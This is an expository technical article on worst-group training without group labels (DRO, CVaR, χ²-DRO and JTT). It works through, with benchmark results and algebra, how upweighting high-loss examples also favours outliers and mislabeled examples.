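# Outliers and mislabeled examples in worst-group training without group labels

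## Worst-group training without group labels, and its reliance on hard examples

A classifier assigns inputs to classes. Its loss on a labeled example is a number that grows as its prediction moves away from the label. Developers usually train a classifier by minimizing its average loss over a set of labeled examples, which is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). A small part of the data contributes little to that average, so a model can do very well overall and still fail on that part.

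Worst-group training is meant to raise a model's worst-group accuracy, which is its lowest accuracy on any of the groups into which the data is divided. Label-free methods have the same goal, but they use only class labels and don't know which group any training example belongs to. Most of them look for examples that the model gets wrong and give those examples more weight. The model also gets mislabeled and corrupted examples wrong, so these methods can give them more weight too.

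### Groups and spurious correlations

The standard illustration is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs in CUB, an existing dataset sorted by species, and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl are labeled "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. The background therefore predicts the label for most images, though it has nothing to do with what makes a bird a waterbird. A link like this, which holds for most training examples but not for the minority groups, is called a spurious correlation. Bird type and background define four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

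In that study, a standard image network trained with ERM reached 97.3% average test accuracy on Waterbirds but only 60.0% on the worst group. It classified every training image correctly, so it had fitted the rare images without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

Three other datasets recur in this literature.

- **CelebA** consists of celebrity photographs, and the task is to tell blond hair from other hair. Gender is the spurious feature. Of 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men, the smallest of four groups.
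- **CivilComments** asks whether an online comment is toxic. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of benchmarks, prepared the version in common use, with 269,038 training comments. Its 16 groups combine eight demographic identities that a comment may mention with the two labels, and they overlap, since one comment can mention several identities.
- **COMPAS** is a table of criminal-justice records for predicting whether a person will reoffend. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, used 5,049 training records and four overlapping groups: White, Others, Male and Female.

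### Why group labels are often missing

Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues studied, uses a group label for every training example to directly minimize the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest. It needs a limit on fitting, such as early stopping, because a network that fits every training image perfectly has no worst group left to improve. On CelebA, Group DRO without such a limit did no better than ERM, with a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. With early stopping, it reached 88.3%.

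Group labels are often hard to get. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) explains that operators of systems such as speech recognizers lack them because they do not ask users for sensitive information or do not know in advance which groups need protection. In lending, it may be illegal even to estimate group membership, as *Robust Fair Clustering with Group Membership Uncertainty Sets* (2024) points out. Labeling also takes a lot of work. To label CivilComments by group, someone has to check each comment for every identity on the list. The relevant groups may also be ones that nobody thought of. For images, *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues, 2022) mentions time of day and camera angle as possible sources of spurious correlation.

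Software can infer the group labels instead, but not dependably. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tried this with the tool SpRAy and found that the inferred labels were often poor for minority groups, with accuracy as low as 20%.

### Training on the worst tail

One family of label-free methods comes from distributionally robust optimization (DRO). ERM minimizes the average loss over the training data, whereas DRO minimizes the highest average loss that any permitted reweighting of those data can produce. The reweighting must be limited, or all the weight would go to the example with the highest loss. The limit depends on α, the smallest group's assumed share of the data.

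Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes the worst-case loss over a permitted set of reweightings of the training data. If a group makes up at least a fraction α of the data, one permitted reweighting keeps only that group, so the worst-case loss is at least as high as the group's own loss. Lowering the worst-case loss therefore limits the loss of every group of at least that size, whichever examples it contains. In practice, the method concentrates on the examples with the highest losses and reselects them as the model changes. The two common versions are CVaR, which averages the loss over the worst fraction α of examples, and χ²-DRO, which limits the reweighting by a chi-square divergence.

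Hashimoto and colleagues used χ²-DRO. They were partly concerned that the gap between groups widens over time, because users whom a system serves badly leave and the next model trains on even fewer of them. They built text-autocomplete systems from tweets, some of them in African-American English, and paid online workers to try the systems. In a simulation based on the workers' answers, DRO raised the median satisfaction of the African-American English group from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and the share who would keep using the system from 0.7 to 0.85. So the method can help real minorities, at least on a task of this kind.

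### Training twice

Two-stage methods train one model to find hard examples and a second model that gives them more weight. The best-known is JTT, which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) presented in *Just Train Twice*. It works as follows:

1. Train a first model with ERM, but only briefly: 60 passes through the data on Waterbirds, one on CelebA, two on CivilComments.
2. Run this model on its own training data and collect every example that it misclassifies. These form the error set.
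3. Build a new training set that contains each example in the error set λ times and every other example once.
4. Train a second model on the new set with ERM.

The first stage has to be brief because a network trained for long enough would fit every training example, leaving the error set empty. A network stopped early tends to have learned the easy background rule and little else. The user has to choose the upweighting factor λ. The published values are large for images, at 100 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. The value is 6 for both CivilComments and MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs.

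On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. They made up 19.1% of the error set, compared with 1.2% of the training data. These figures imply that the error set had roughly 260 images, about one in twenty of the training images. At λ = 100, copies of those images make up about 85% of the second training set, so any image that enters the error set by mistake also gets a great deal of weight.

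The results were still good. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The first figure in each cell is from Liu and colleagues (2021), and the second is from a comparison by Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. That comparison did not include CVaR.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
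|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 / 62.6 | 47.2 / 47.7 | 57.4 / 58.6 |
| CVaR | 75.9 / – | 64.4 / – | 60.5 / – |
| JTT | 86.7 / 83.8 | 81.1 / 81.5 | 69.3 / 69.3 |
| Group DRO (needs group labels) | 91.4 / 90.6 | 88.9 / 89.3 | 69.9 / 69.0 |

The results in the CivilComments column may owe more to class balancing than to the search for hard examples. Koh and colleagues reached 69.2% there by balancing toxic and non-toxic comments, without searching for hard examples. JTT's error set on this dataset also seems to contain the rare class more than any neglected group. Toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in it as in the training data, almost regardless of the identity they mentioned, and non-toxic comments were more than ten times rarer.

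JTT trains without group labels, but Liu and colleagues chose λ and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on a smaller, held-out validation set that had them. When they chose by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, below their ERM baseline on both. The validation set can be small, since 119 labeled images were enough on Waterbirds.

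### The shared assumption

JTT selects its hard examples once, while DRO keeps revising its selection. Both treat high loss as the sign of a neglected group. Jo and colleagues call this the central weakness of methods that select examples by loss or misclassification, writing that the approach "hinges on high-loss samples being informative."

For DRO, Hashimoto and colleagues described when the assumption is safe. The upper bound on group loss is close to the true value if losses differ much more between groups than within them. In the extreme case, everyone in a group has the same loss, and the examples with the highest loss are the worst group. The assumption fails when a group does well on average but has a tail of badly fitted members about as large as the smallest group. DRO then concentrates on that tail, even though the group as a whole was already well served.

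Real data fall somewhere in between, even when they contain no errors. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the tail that CVaR trained on, varying over the course of training. They made up 19.1% of JTT's error set, which is better but still leaves four fifths to other groups. Judging from the published figures, about half of the error set was waterbirds on water, which the background rule classifies correctly. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the waterbird label. These images were still useful, since removing them lowered JTT's worst-group accuracy by six points. In another test, replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points. This suggests that JTT needs the right mix of groups in the error set, and that the particular images hardly matter. That is encouraging as long as the images in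 the error set are valid examples of their groups.

### Outliers, and the opposite advice

Some hard examples may be outliers, which are training examples that do not come from the distribution the model should learn, such as corrupted images or mislabeled items. Jo and colleagues distinguish two patterns of label noise, the collective term for wrong labels. Under symmetric label noise, every training label is equally likely to be flipped. Under subgroup-concentrated label noise, the errors are confined to certain groups, which in their experiments are the minorities.

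Outliers and label noise both occur in ordinary datasets. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) reports an error rate of about 4% in the species labels of CUB, the source of the Waterbirds photographs, though a wrong species changes the Waterbirds label only if it confuses a landbird with a waterbird. CivilComments labels are majority votes of at least ten crowdworkers, and Koh and colleagues warn that they might be noisier for some identities, because people may disagree more often about comments that mention those identities.

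One Waterbirds image shows a duck pasted onto a forest background and correctly labeled "waterbird". Another shows a sparrow on a forest background, mislabeled "waterbird". A model that relies on the background predicts "landbird" for both, so its loss is high on both. JTT puts both in the error set and copies each 100 times. The method is meant to find examples like the duck, but the loss does not distinguish them from mislabeled examples like the sparrow, which teach the second model something false.

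JTT gives more weight to examples the model gets wrong, but people who work on outliers have long taken a high loss as a reason to remove an example. In *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, Shen and Sanghavi (2018) proposed a procedure that, in each round, keeps a fixed fraction of the training examples, those with the smallest current loss, and updates the model on these alone. This cleans the data if the bad examples are the ones with high loss. But the 56 waterbirds on land also have high loss under a model that relies on the background, so they would be among the first examples discarded. Zeng and colleagues point out that minority groups need more weight and outliers need to be removed, yet the two can be hard to tell apart.

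Hashimoto and colleagues noted this problem in 2018. They wrote that their kind of robustness "runs counter to classical robust estimation for rejecting outlier samples", since an adversary can create a high-loss group that looks just like a minority group. They added that heavy noise also loosens DRO's upper bound on group loss. They left open whether algorithms can be "both fair to unknown latent groups and robust". Zhai and colleagues reported a positive answer in 2021, but a year later Zeng and colleagues quoted the question as still open.

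## Why weighting by loss favours mislabeled examples

Simple algebra shows that mislabeled examples can fill the whole tail in DRO once the share of wrong labels reaches α. It also shows that randomly flipped labels make up most of JTT's error set once they are more common than the first model's own mistakes.

### The weights in CVaR and χ²-DRO

The risk of a model is its expected loss. Write ℓ for the loss on one example and E for an average over the training data. Worst-group training tries to lower the worst-group risk:

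worst-group risk = max over groups k of E[ℓ | group k]

Nobody can compute this without group labels, so DRO minimizes the worst case over permitted reweightings instead:

DRO risk = max over Q of the average of ℓ under Q, subject to D(Q, P) ≤ ρ

Here P is the training distribution, Q is a reweighting of it, and ρ is the limit on the distance D between them.

CVaR and χ²-DRO measure distance differently. CVaR caps each example's weight separately at 1/α times its ordinary value, which is 1/n in a training set of n examples, so the cap is 1/(αn). To maximize the average loss, CVaR gives this full weight to the example with the highest loss, then to the next, and so on until the weights add up to 1. The αn examples with the highest loss therefore get equal weight, and the rest get none. χ²-DRO limits the average squared change in the weights, so a few examples can get far more weight than others.

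Both problems have an equivalent form, called the dual, which replaces the search over reweightings with a search over one number, a loss threshold t. Zhai and colleagues give the two duals as follows:

CVaR = min over t of { t + (1/α) · E[(ℓ − t)₊] }

χ²-DRO risk = min over t of { t + c · √E[(ℓ − t)₊²] }, where c = √(1 + (1/α − 1)²)

The term (ℓ − t)₊ is the amount by which the loss ℓ exceeds the threshold t, or zero if it does not. An example's weight in training is the factor that multiplies the gradient of its loss. In both CVaR and χ²-DRO, examples with losses below t get zero weight. CVaR gives every example above t the same weight, 1/α. In χ²-DRO, the term is squared, which makes the weight proportional to ℓ − t, so an example that exceeds the threshold by 4 gets four times the weight of one that exceeds it by 1.

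Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a one-dimensional problem of choosing a single number close to the data of two groups, one of which has only 10% of the points. ERM gives about −1, where the majority is. The fairest choice is 0, halfway between the groups, and χ²-DRO comes close to it because it drops points near its estimate and gives distant ones more weight. It would also give more weight to a distant point that was a recording error.

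With mislabeled examples, χ²-DRO's proportional weights can do more damage than CVaR's equal ones. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the recorded label. Suppose a model gives the correct label of a minority example a probability of 30%, for a loss of 1.2. It gives the true class of an easy majority example 99%, but that example is mislabeled as the other class, which gets only 1%, so the loss is 4.6. With a threshold of 1, CVaR weights the two examples equally, while χ²-DRO gives the mislabeled one about 18 times as much weight. The loss on a wrong label rises as the model becomes surer of the right one, so when training goes well, the loss falls on minority examples and rises on mislabeled ones.

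### How wrong labels defeat the bound

On clean data, DRO has a guarantee. Zhai and colleagues proved that

worst-group risk ≤ CVaR ≤ χ²-DRO risk

if α is the share of the smallest group. The first inequality holds because CVaR's cap permits a reweighting that keeps only one group: with the weight spread evenly over at least a share α of the data, no example gets more than 1/α times its ordinary weight. The second inequality holds because, for α up to one half, every reweighting that respects CVaR's cap also satisfies the chi-square limit. χ²-DRO searches a larger set and gives a looser bound. Zhai (2025), in *Contextures*, a doctoral thesis, restates the guarantee for a whole family of DRO methods, on the condition that the smallest group has at most about 37% of the data.

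The proof does not depend on the labels being correct. If some are wrong, the bound still holds for the loss against the recorded labels, but a low value may no longer mean the model is good.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples in two classes, 500 of them from a minority group, and 1,000 labels chosen at random are flipped. Set α to 5%. A model that always gives the true class a probability of 99% has a loss of 4.6 on the flipped examples and 0.01 on all others. The 500 examples with the highest loss are all flipped, so its CVaR is 4.6. A model that has learned nothing and gives both classes 50% has a loss of 0.69 on every example, so its CVaR is 0.69. CVaR ranks the useless model as better, and so does χ²-DRO, because each model's χ²-DRO risk equals its CVaR. The ordinary average loss ranks them correctly, at 0.47 for the accurate model and 0.69 for the useless one.

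If 200 labels were wrong instead of 1,000, mislabeled examples would take up two fifths of the accurate model's tail rather than all of it. But α is often very small, because the groups that need protection are small. When Liu and colleagues tuned CVaR on validation data, the best α for CelebA was about 0.0085. At that setting, an error rate of just under 1% is enough to fill the tail. On Waterbirds, the best α was 0.2, so filling the tail would take a much higher error rate.

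### When DRO returns the same classifier as ERM

DRO has a further weakness in classification, even when all labels are correct. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, studied DRO with f-divergences, a family of distance measures that includes chi-square. Their first theorem uses the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a misclassified example and 0 for a correct one. They proved that, as long as the DRO risk is below 1, one model has a lower DRO risk than another exactly when it has a lower ordinary error rate, so the two objectives have the same best models.

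Under 0-1 loss, CVaR depends only on how many errors a model makes, not on which groups they fall in. Suppose that a model misclassifies 490 of 10,000 examples and α is 5%. The tail holds 500 examples, 490 of them errors, so CVaR is 98% whether those errors are all in the minority or all in the majority. With 500 or more errors, CVaR is 100%. A developer who chooses settings by the DRO risk under 0-1 loss is therefore in effect choosing them by average accuracy, and doing that erased JTT's gains on Waterbirds and CelebA.

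The 0-1 loss gives no useful gradient, so classifiers train on substitutes, such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues' second theorem covers these substitutes. If the model can represent any function and has access to the true training distribution, DRO and ERM both lead to the classifier that makes the fewest errors on that distribution.

No real model meets these strong conditions. The third theorem holds under much weaker ones, for any model with a single numerical output, including a deep network. For such a model, any point where DRO training can settle is also a point where ERM can settle with a "steeper" loss. A steeper loss multiplies the gradient of the original loss by a factor that never falls as the loss rises. The weights from the duals are factors of this kind, with a step for CVaR and a rising line for χ²-DRO. DRO without groups therefore amounts to ordinary training with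 a loss that is more sensitive to outliers.

Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to letting each example have its own weight, which means the worst-case weighting favours whichever examples have high loss. If all members of a group must share one weight, the theorems no longer apply, but someone then has to supply the groups.

Hu and colleagues compared DRO with ERM using linear classifiers on eight datasets. DRO had a higher average error on all eight, for instance 30.8% against 25.2% on a set of satellite images. Under an unfavorable change in class proportions, which DRO should handle well, it did better than ERM on two datasets, the same on one and worse on five. They suggest that DRO did worse because it is sensitive to outliers, though they did not test this by removing any.

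The theorems are consistent with the gains Hashimoto and colleagues found in text autocomplete, because the argument about 0-1 loss applies only to classification. A steeper loss can help where the training loss is itself a reasonable measure of performance.

### How flipped labels fill the error set

JTT's error set depends only on whether the first model classifies each example correctly, so counting errors is enough to find its makeup. If the same 10,000 examples all have correct labels, and the first model misclassifies 60% of the 500 minority examples and 2% of the 9,500 majority examples, the error set contains 300 minority and 190 majority examples. The minority then makes up 61% of the error set, which is a good result for a group with 5% of the data.

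Now flip 10% of the labels at random and leave the model's predictions as they were. Two things happen:

- Of the 9,510 examples that the model classified correctly, 951 now have a wrong label that disagrees with the prediction. They enter the error set.
- Of the 490 that it misclassified, 49 now have a wrong label that agrees with the prediction. They leave the error set.

The new error set has 951 + 441 = 1,392 members, of which 68% are mislabeled and only 19% are correctly labeled minority examples. The minority's share fell because the set grew much larger. The model has not become any worse at finding the minority, since 270 of the original 300 examples are still in the set.

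| Labels flipped | Size of error set | Mislabeled | Correctly labeled minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 490 | 0% | 61% |
| 1% | 580 | 16% | 51% |
| 5% | 941 | 51% | 30% |
| 10% | 1,392 | 68% | 19% |
| 20% | 2,294 | 83% | 10% |

In general, let η be the share of flipped labels and e the first model's error rate against the true labels. The mislabeled share of the error set is

η(1 − e) / [η(1 − e) + (1 − η)e]

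This fraction is more than half when η exceeds e, which is 4.9% in the example, and it is higher than η whenever e is below one half. Any first model that is right more than half the time therefore selects mislabeled examples at a higher rate than they occur in the data, and the more accurate the model, the larger the fraction of its selected examples that are mislabeled.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Group Robustness Under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*, proved a related theorem about examples ranked by their error. They assume two classes, many two-valued features that each carry some information about the true class, and a linear model fitted to labels of which a share η are flipped. Among the share s of examples with the highest error, the probability that an example is mislabeled is at least

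min(1, η/s) − C/√d

where d is the number of features and C does not depend on d. With many features the last term is negligible. If s is smaller than η, nearly all of the selected examples are mislabeled. If s is larger, the selection contains nearly all the mislabeled examples there are.

The proof depends on the model being accurate. Symmetric noise shrinks all of the model's coefficients by the same factor, 1 − 2η, which leaves its decisions unchanged. With enough informative features, the model predicts the true class of almost every example, so nearly every disagreement with a recorded label is a labeling error. In the worked example, the error set is 13.9% of the data and η/s is 72%, close to the actual 68%. The difference is the 49 flipped examples whose wrong labels match the model's wrong predictions. The theorem's setting has almost no such examples, and hardly any minority that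 the model truly gets wrong, so the theorem applies less directly to data with a strong spurious correlation. Oh and colleagues use the result to argue for ranking examples by the model's uncertainty instead of its loss.

An error set can contain many unwanted examples without much harm if their labels are right. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a detection method that flagged about twice as many Waterbirds images as there are minority images, yet retraining with more weight on the flagged images raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. The paper's explanation is that extra weight on a correctly classified majority example does little harm. The evidence comes from one dataset and a single training run, but the arithmetic of cross-entropy supports the explanation. An example pulls on the model's output in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the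 model gives to the recorded label. For an easy example with the right label, 1 − p might be 0.01, but if the same example were mislabeled, it would be 0.99 and the pull would be in the wrong direction.

### When upweighting teaches the reversed label

The flipped examples in the worked example make up 10% of the original data, but they would make up 64% of the second training set at λ = 100, the upweighting factor JTT uses for Waterbirds.

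Consider a collection of images that look alike and have the same true class, and suppose that the first model classifies them correctly. A share η have flipped labels. Only those disagree with the model's prediction, so JTT upweights exactly the flipped ones. The total weight behind the wrong label is λη, and the weight behind the right label is 1 − η. A second model that follows the greater weight learns the wrong label once

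λη > 1 − η, or equivalently λ > (1 − η)/η

With 10% of labels flipped, the wrong label outweighs the correct one for any λ above 9. With 20% flipped, the threshold falls to 4. It is 3 for CMNIST, a benchmark of colored handwritten digits that, as Jo and colleagues point out, contains 25% label noise by construction. For a fixed λ, the wrong label outweighs the correct one once the fraction of flipped labels, η, exceeds 1/(1 + λ). That limit is about 1% for the published Waterbirds setting of λ = 100, about 2% for CelebA's 50, and about 14% for the 6 used on CivilComments.

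Among images that the first model gets wrong, by contrast, JTT upweights the correctly labeled ones, so the correct label carries more total weight as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped. Past the threshold, the ideal second model therefore predicts the opposite of the first model everywhere. In the worked example, it would be right on 60% of the minority and 2% of the majority. Oh and colleagues observed something like this in practice, measuring accuracies far below chance for JTT on Waterbirds with 30% of labels flipped.

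This calculation is idealized, so the exact thresholds should not be taken as predictions. It assumes that flipped labels do not affect the first model and that the second model cannot distinguish flipped examples from similar ones. If the second model treats all majority examples alike, the correctly labeled ones that the first model misclassified also favor the right label, which raises the threshold at 10% noise from 9 to 11. Having more classes also raises the threshold, because random label errors are spread over several wrong labels. With three classes, the threshold at 10% noise is 18.

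The distribution of label errors across groups matters as much as their number. Jo and colleagues test subgroup-concentrated noise at rates of up to 60%. In the worked example, a 60% rate flips 300 minority labels and no others. The error set shrinks to 430 members, only 28% of them mislabeled, so it looks much cleaner than under 10% symmetric noise. But it now contains 120 minority examples with wrong labels and 120 with right ones, so upweighting favors neither. Outside the error set, wrong minority labels outnumber right ones by 180 to 80, so wrong labels carry more total weight in the minority group for every value of λ.

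### Memorization

All of these calculations assume the models do not fit the wrong labels. A large network trained for long enough does fit them, so the error set loses the mislabeled examples as well as the minority examples.

JTT's results therefore depend heavily on when the first stage of training stops. Oh and colleagues note that networks tend to fit correctly labeled examples first and wrong labels later, so mislabeled examples stand out most clearly in the briefly trained networks that JTT relies on. Liu and colleagues varied the first stage on Waterbirds from 20 to 100 passes through the data, and worst-group accuracy was high only from about 40 to 60. A network trained for longer would fit some of the wrong labels, but also some of the minority examples that JTT is meant to find.

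Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that memorization in the second stage cancels the effect of the weights. Their simplest case is a linear model with more parameters than training examples, trained by gradient descent on squared error. Every step moves the parameters by some combination of the training inputs, and the weights change only the proportions. If no input is a combination of the others, exactly one point that such steps can reach fits all the labels, so training that brings the loss to zero must end there, whatever the weights. In a demonstration with six images of digits (five zeros and a one), ERM, fixed reweighting and Group DRO all arrived at the same parameters.

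The same study extends the result to very wide networks, provided that each example's weight settles at a positive value. JTT's weights of λ and 1 meet that condition. Regularization, a penalty that discourages the model from fitting the data too closely, makes little difference unless it is strong enough to make the fit to the training data clearly worse. Real networks are not infinitely wide, but the theory is consistent with the failure of Group DRO on CelebA when nothing limited the fit.

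Raising an image's weight from 1 to 100 therefore makes little difference to a network that fits every training example, whether the image is mislabeled or from a minority group. Zhai's thesis describes one way to keep the weights effective in classification, by replacing the logistic loss with one that falls more slowly as the model becomes more confident. In a test on the same six digits, this kept the reweighted models different from the ERM model. It would also preserve the influence of weights on mislabeled examples.

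Users of JTT rely on strong regularization. In their Waterbirds experiments, Oh and colleagues set the penalty on large parameters to 1.0 for JTT and 0.0001 for ERM. The larger penalty is meant to stop the second model from memorizing the training set, but the model still trains on whatever labels the error set contains, including any wrong ones.

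## Evidence from errors already present in the data

The calculations so far used invented errors and idealized models. Zhai and colleagues looked for the same problem in COMPAS, the set of criminal-justice records, without adding any errors. They trained a small neural network on it with ERM, CVaR and χ²-DRO, and tracked test accuracy over epochs (passes through the training data).

### The COMPAS experiment

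Both DRO methods did worse than ERM, on average and on the worst group, and their accuracy jumped up and down between epochs. Yet the loss that DRO minimizes fell steadily on training and test data. Zhai and colleagues concluded that the optimization was working and that outliers in the data caused the low, unstable accuracy.

To test this, they deleted likely outliers from the training set:

1. Train a network with ERM.
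2. Delete the 200 training records with the highest loss.
3. Start again with a fresh network on the remaining records, until five rounds are complete.

Researchers removed 1,000 of the 5,049 records and ran ERM and two DRO methods on the remaining 4,049. Both DRO methods became accurate and stable. The researchers then randomly flipped 20% of the remaining labels, about 810. ERM's performance barely changed, but both DRO methods lost accuracy and became unstable again.

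The last step is a controlled comparison in which only the labels changed, so the wrong labels must have caused the damage. The deletion step is harder to interpret because a high loss does not prove that a record is wrong. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may delete some valid records and keep some outliers.

### Whether the deleted records were errors

Reoffending is hard to predict. ERM reached only 69% accuracy on COMPAS, so many of the high-loss records may contain no errors and describe people who did not behave as expected from their history.

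A simplified calculation shows that such records could produce all three results without any recording errors. Zhai and colleagues used α = 0.5 for their main COMPAS results, which lets CVaR double the weight of any record. If 31% of outcomes go against the model's prediction, CVaR can give them 62% of the total weight. A confident model then loses more on those records than it gains on the others, so CVaR is lowest when the model gives both outcomes a probability of 50%. When predictions are that close to 50%, a tiny change in the parameters can reverse many of them. Accuracy then jumps around while the loss hardly changes, as in the experiment.

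CVaR has this problem when more than 25% of outcomes go against the prediction, and χ²-DRO has it above about 15%. On the full training set, the share is about 31%, or 1,550 records. Deleting 1,000 of these records lowers the share to about 14%, below both limits. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels then raises it to about 28%, above both.

The calculation assumes that all records are equally predictable and that the model does as well on training data as on test data, so the close fit is partly luck. But the fit is still a reason to doubt that COMPAS contains many bad records. DRO may do badly on any task where the outcome is uncertain enough, even if every label is correct.

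Zhai and colleagues did not report which groups the deleted records came from, or what happens after deleting 1,000 records at random. COMPAS is also a poor dataset for detecting harm to a minority. ERM's worst-group accuracy there is only half a percentage point below its average accuracy, so worst-group training has almost no gap to close.

### Untrimmed DRO on larger datasets

Zhai and colleagues also compared the methods on CelebA and CivilComments, each with 16 overlapping groups. The table shows their 2021 results in percent, with worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy second.

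| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | χ²-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 / 69.3 | 68.2 / 68.5 | 67.3 / 67.9 |
| CelebA | 53.9 / 95.0 | 66.4 / 82.8 | 67.8 / 83.9 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 / 92.0 | 63.9 / 89.1 | 65.6 / 90.1 |

Natural errors do not always ruin DRO. On COMPAS, the losses are small but larger than the uncertainty in the measurements. On CivilComments, the differences in worst-group accuracy are well within the uncertainty, as the 95% confidence interval for CVaR is 4.4 points either way. On CelebA, both DRO methods beat ERM by more than 12 points on the worst group, though their average accuracy was 11 or 12 points lower.

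The size of the tail may explain part of the gain on CelebA. CVaR did best there at α = 0.1, which gives a tail of about 16,000 images. Zhai and colleagues guess that about 0.5% of CelebA is noise, because trimming that fraction worked best. That would be about 800 images, or at most 5% of the tail. But tail size cannot be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues found a similar gain for CVaR on CelebA with α at about 0.0085, where 800 noisy images would fill more than half the tail. Either CelebA has fewer errors than that, or many of them don't have a high loss, or CVaR can tolerate more of them than the algebra suggests.

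DRO was also unstable on CelebA. The next table shows how much test accuracy varied between epochs, as a standard deviation in percentage points.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.7 | 8.6 |
| CVaR | 11.5 | 21.5 |
| χ²-DRO | 8.9 | 19.1 |

With swings this large, the result depends heavily on which epoch the developer keeps. In the main comparison, Zhai and colleagues kept the epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. They also tried choosing the epoch without those labels, using α = 0.2 for both DRO methods. When they kept the epoch with the highest average accuracy, worst-group accuracy was 45.8% for ERM, 39.3% for CVaR and 20.7% for χ²-DRO. Choosing the epoch with the lowest CVaR on the validation set gave much the same ranking. DRO's advantage on CelebA therefore depended on using group labels to choose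 the epoch, even though training used none.

CVaR's performance also depends on α. With α set to 0.2 instead of 0.1, its worst-group accuracy was only 49.9%, below ERM's, even when group labels were used to choose the epoch.

Zhai and colleagues did not repeat the deletion experiment on CelebA, so it is less clear that outliers cause the instability there. Trimming the highest losses during training reduced the swings in worst-group accuracy, but most of them remained, which suggests that outliers are not the only cause.

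### Eight datasets with linear classifiers

Zhai and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues' experiments as further evidence that DRO can do worse than ERM. The table gives the full results as percent error, averaged over 50 random train-test splits of each dataset. "Shifted error" is the error under an unfavorable change in class proportions. The last column is for a version of DRO that gives all members of a class the same weight.

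| Dataset | Ordinary error: ERM | Ordinary error: DRO | Shifted error: ERM | Shifted error: DRO | Shifted error: DRO over classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blood | 22.4 | 26.7 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| adult | 15.3 | 15.4 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| fourclass | 24.0 | 25.7 | 36.9 | 38.0 | 29.5 |
| phishing | 6.1 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| 20news | 28.9 | 30.6 | 44.1 | 45.0 | 40.0 |
| satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
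| letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| mnist | 10.0 | 11.5 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 13.8 |

DRO's higher ordinary error is expected. DRO clearly reduced shifted error only on "blood", where its results also varied widely across splits.

In a second experiment, closer to the problem of hidden groups, Hu and colleagues merged the original classes of four datasets into fewer, broader ones, so that each new class contained several subgroups. They measured the error under an unfavorable change in the subgroups' proportions. DRO without group labels did worse than ERM on all four datasets. On "letter", its error was 60.1%, compared with 52.1% for ERM. When they supplied the subgroups and made all members of each share one weight, the error fell to 43.0%.

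Outliers could explain this pattern, because a single bad example cannot get extra weight of its own when its whole group shares one weight. Hu and colleagues' theorems, which apply even when every label is correct, could also explain it, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations. Hu and colleagues also fixed DRO's limit on reweighting in advance, whereas Zhai and colleagues tuned the limit, which might have helped in Hu and colleagues' experiments as well.

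### Upweighting hard examples in real data

Oh and colleagues tested a simpler way of favoring hard examples on Davis, one of two datasets in their study about how strongly drugs bind to proteins. In this regression task, the model predicts a number instead of a class. Davis records no value below 5, so pairs that bind very weakly and pairs that don't bind at all can get the same number. So some of its labels are inexact even though nobody corrupted them.

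As a baseline, Oh and colleagues oversampled the 500 training examples with the highest loss. The worst-group error, which this was meant to reduce, rose from 0.860 under ERM to 1.196, an increase of 39%. Hu and colleagues had warned that in regression with a steeper loss, "learning can be extremely sensitive to outliers". Noisy measurements may not be the whole cause, though, because repeating any 500 unusual examples could make a model overfit them even if their values were exact.

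*Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi, 2022) shows more directly what the hard examples are. It applies JTT to two datasets of sentence pairs. In FEVER, the model classifies a piece of evidence as supporting a claim, refuting it or not settling it. In MultiNLI, it classifies one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. Negation words such as "not" and "never" are the spurious feature in both. They mostly appear in refuted claims and contradictions, so the minority groups are the pairs that contain a negation but belong to another class.

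Before the second round of training, Chen and colleagues removed outliers from JTT's error set. They measured how far each example lay from the center of its class in the network's last hidden layer, allowing for how spread out the class was, and flagged the most distant ones. This removed 2,077 examples from the error set for FEVER and 1,821 from the one for MultiNLI.

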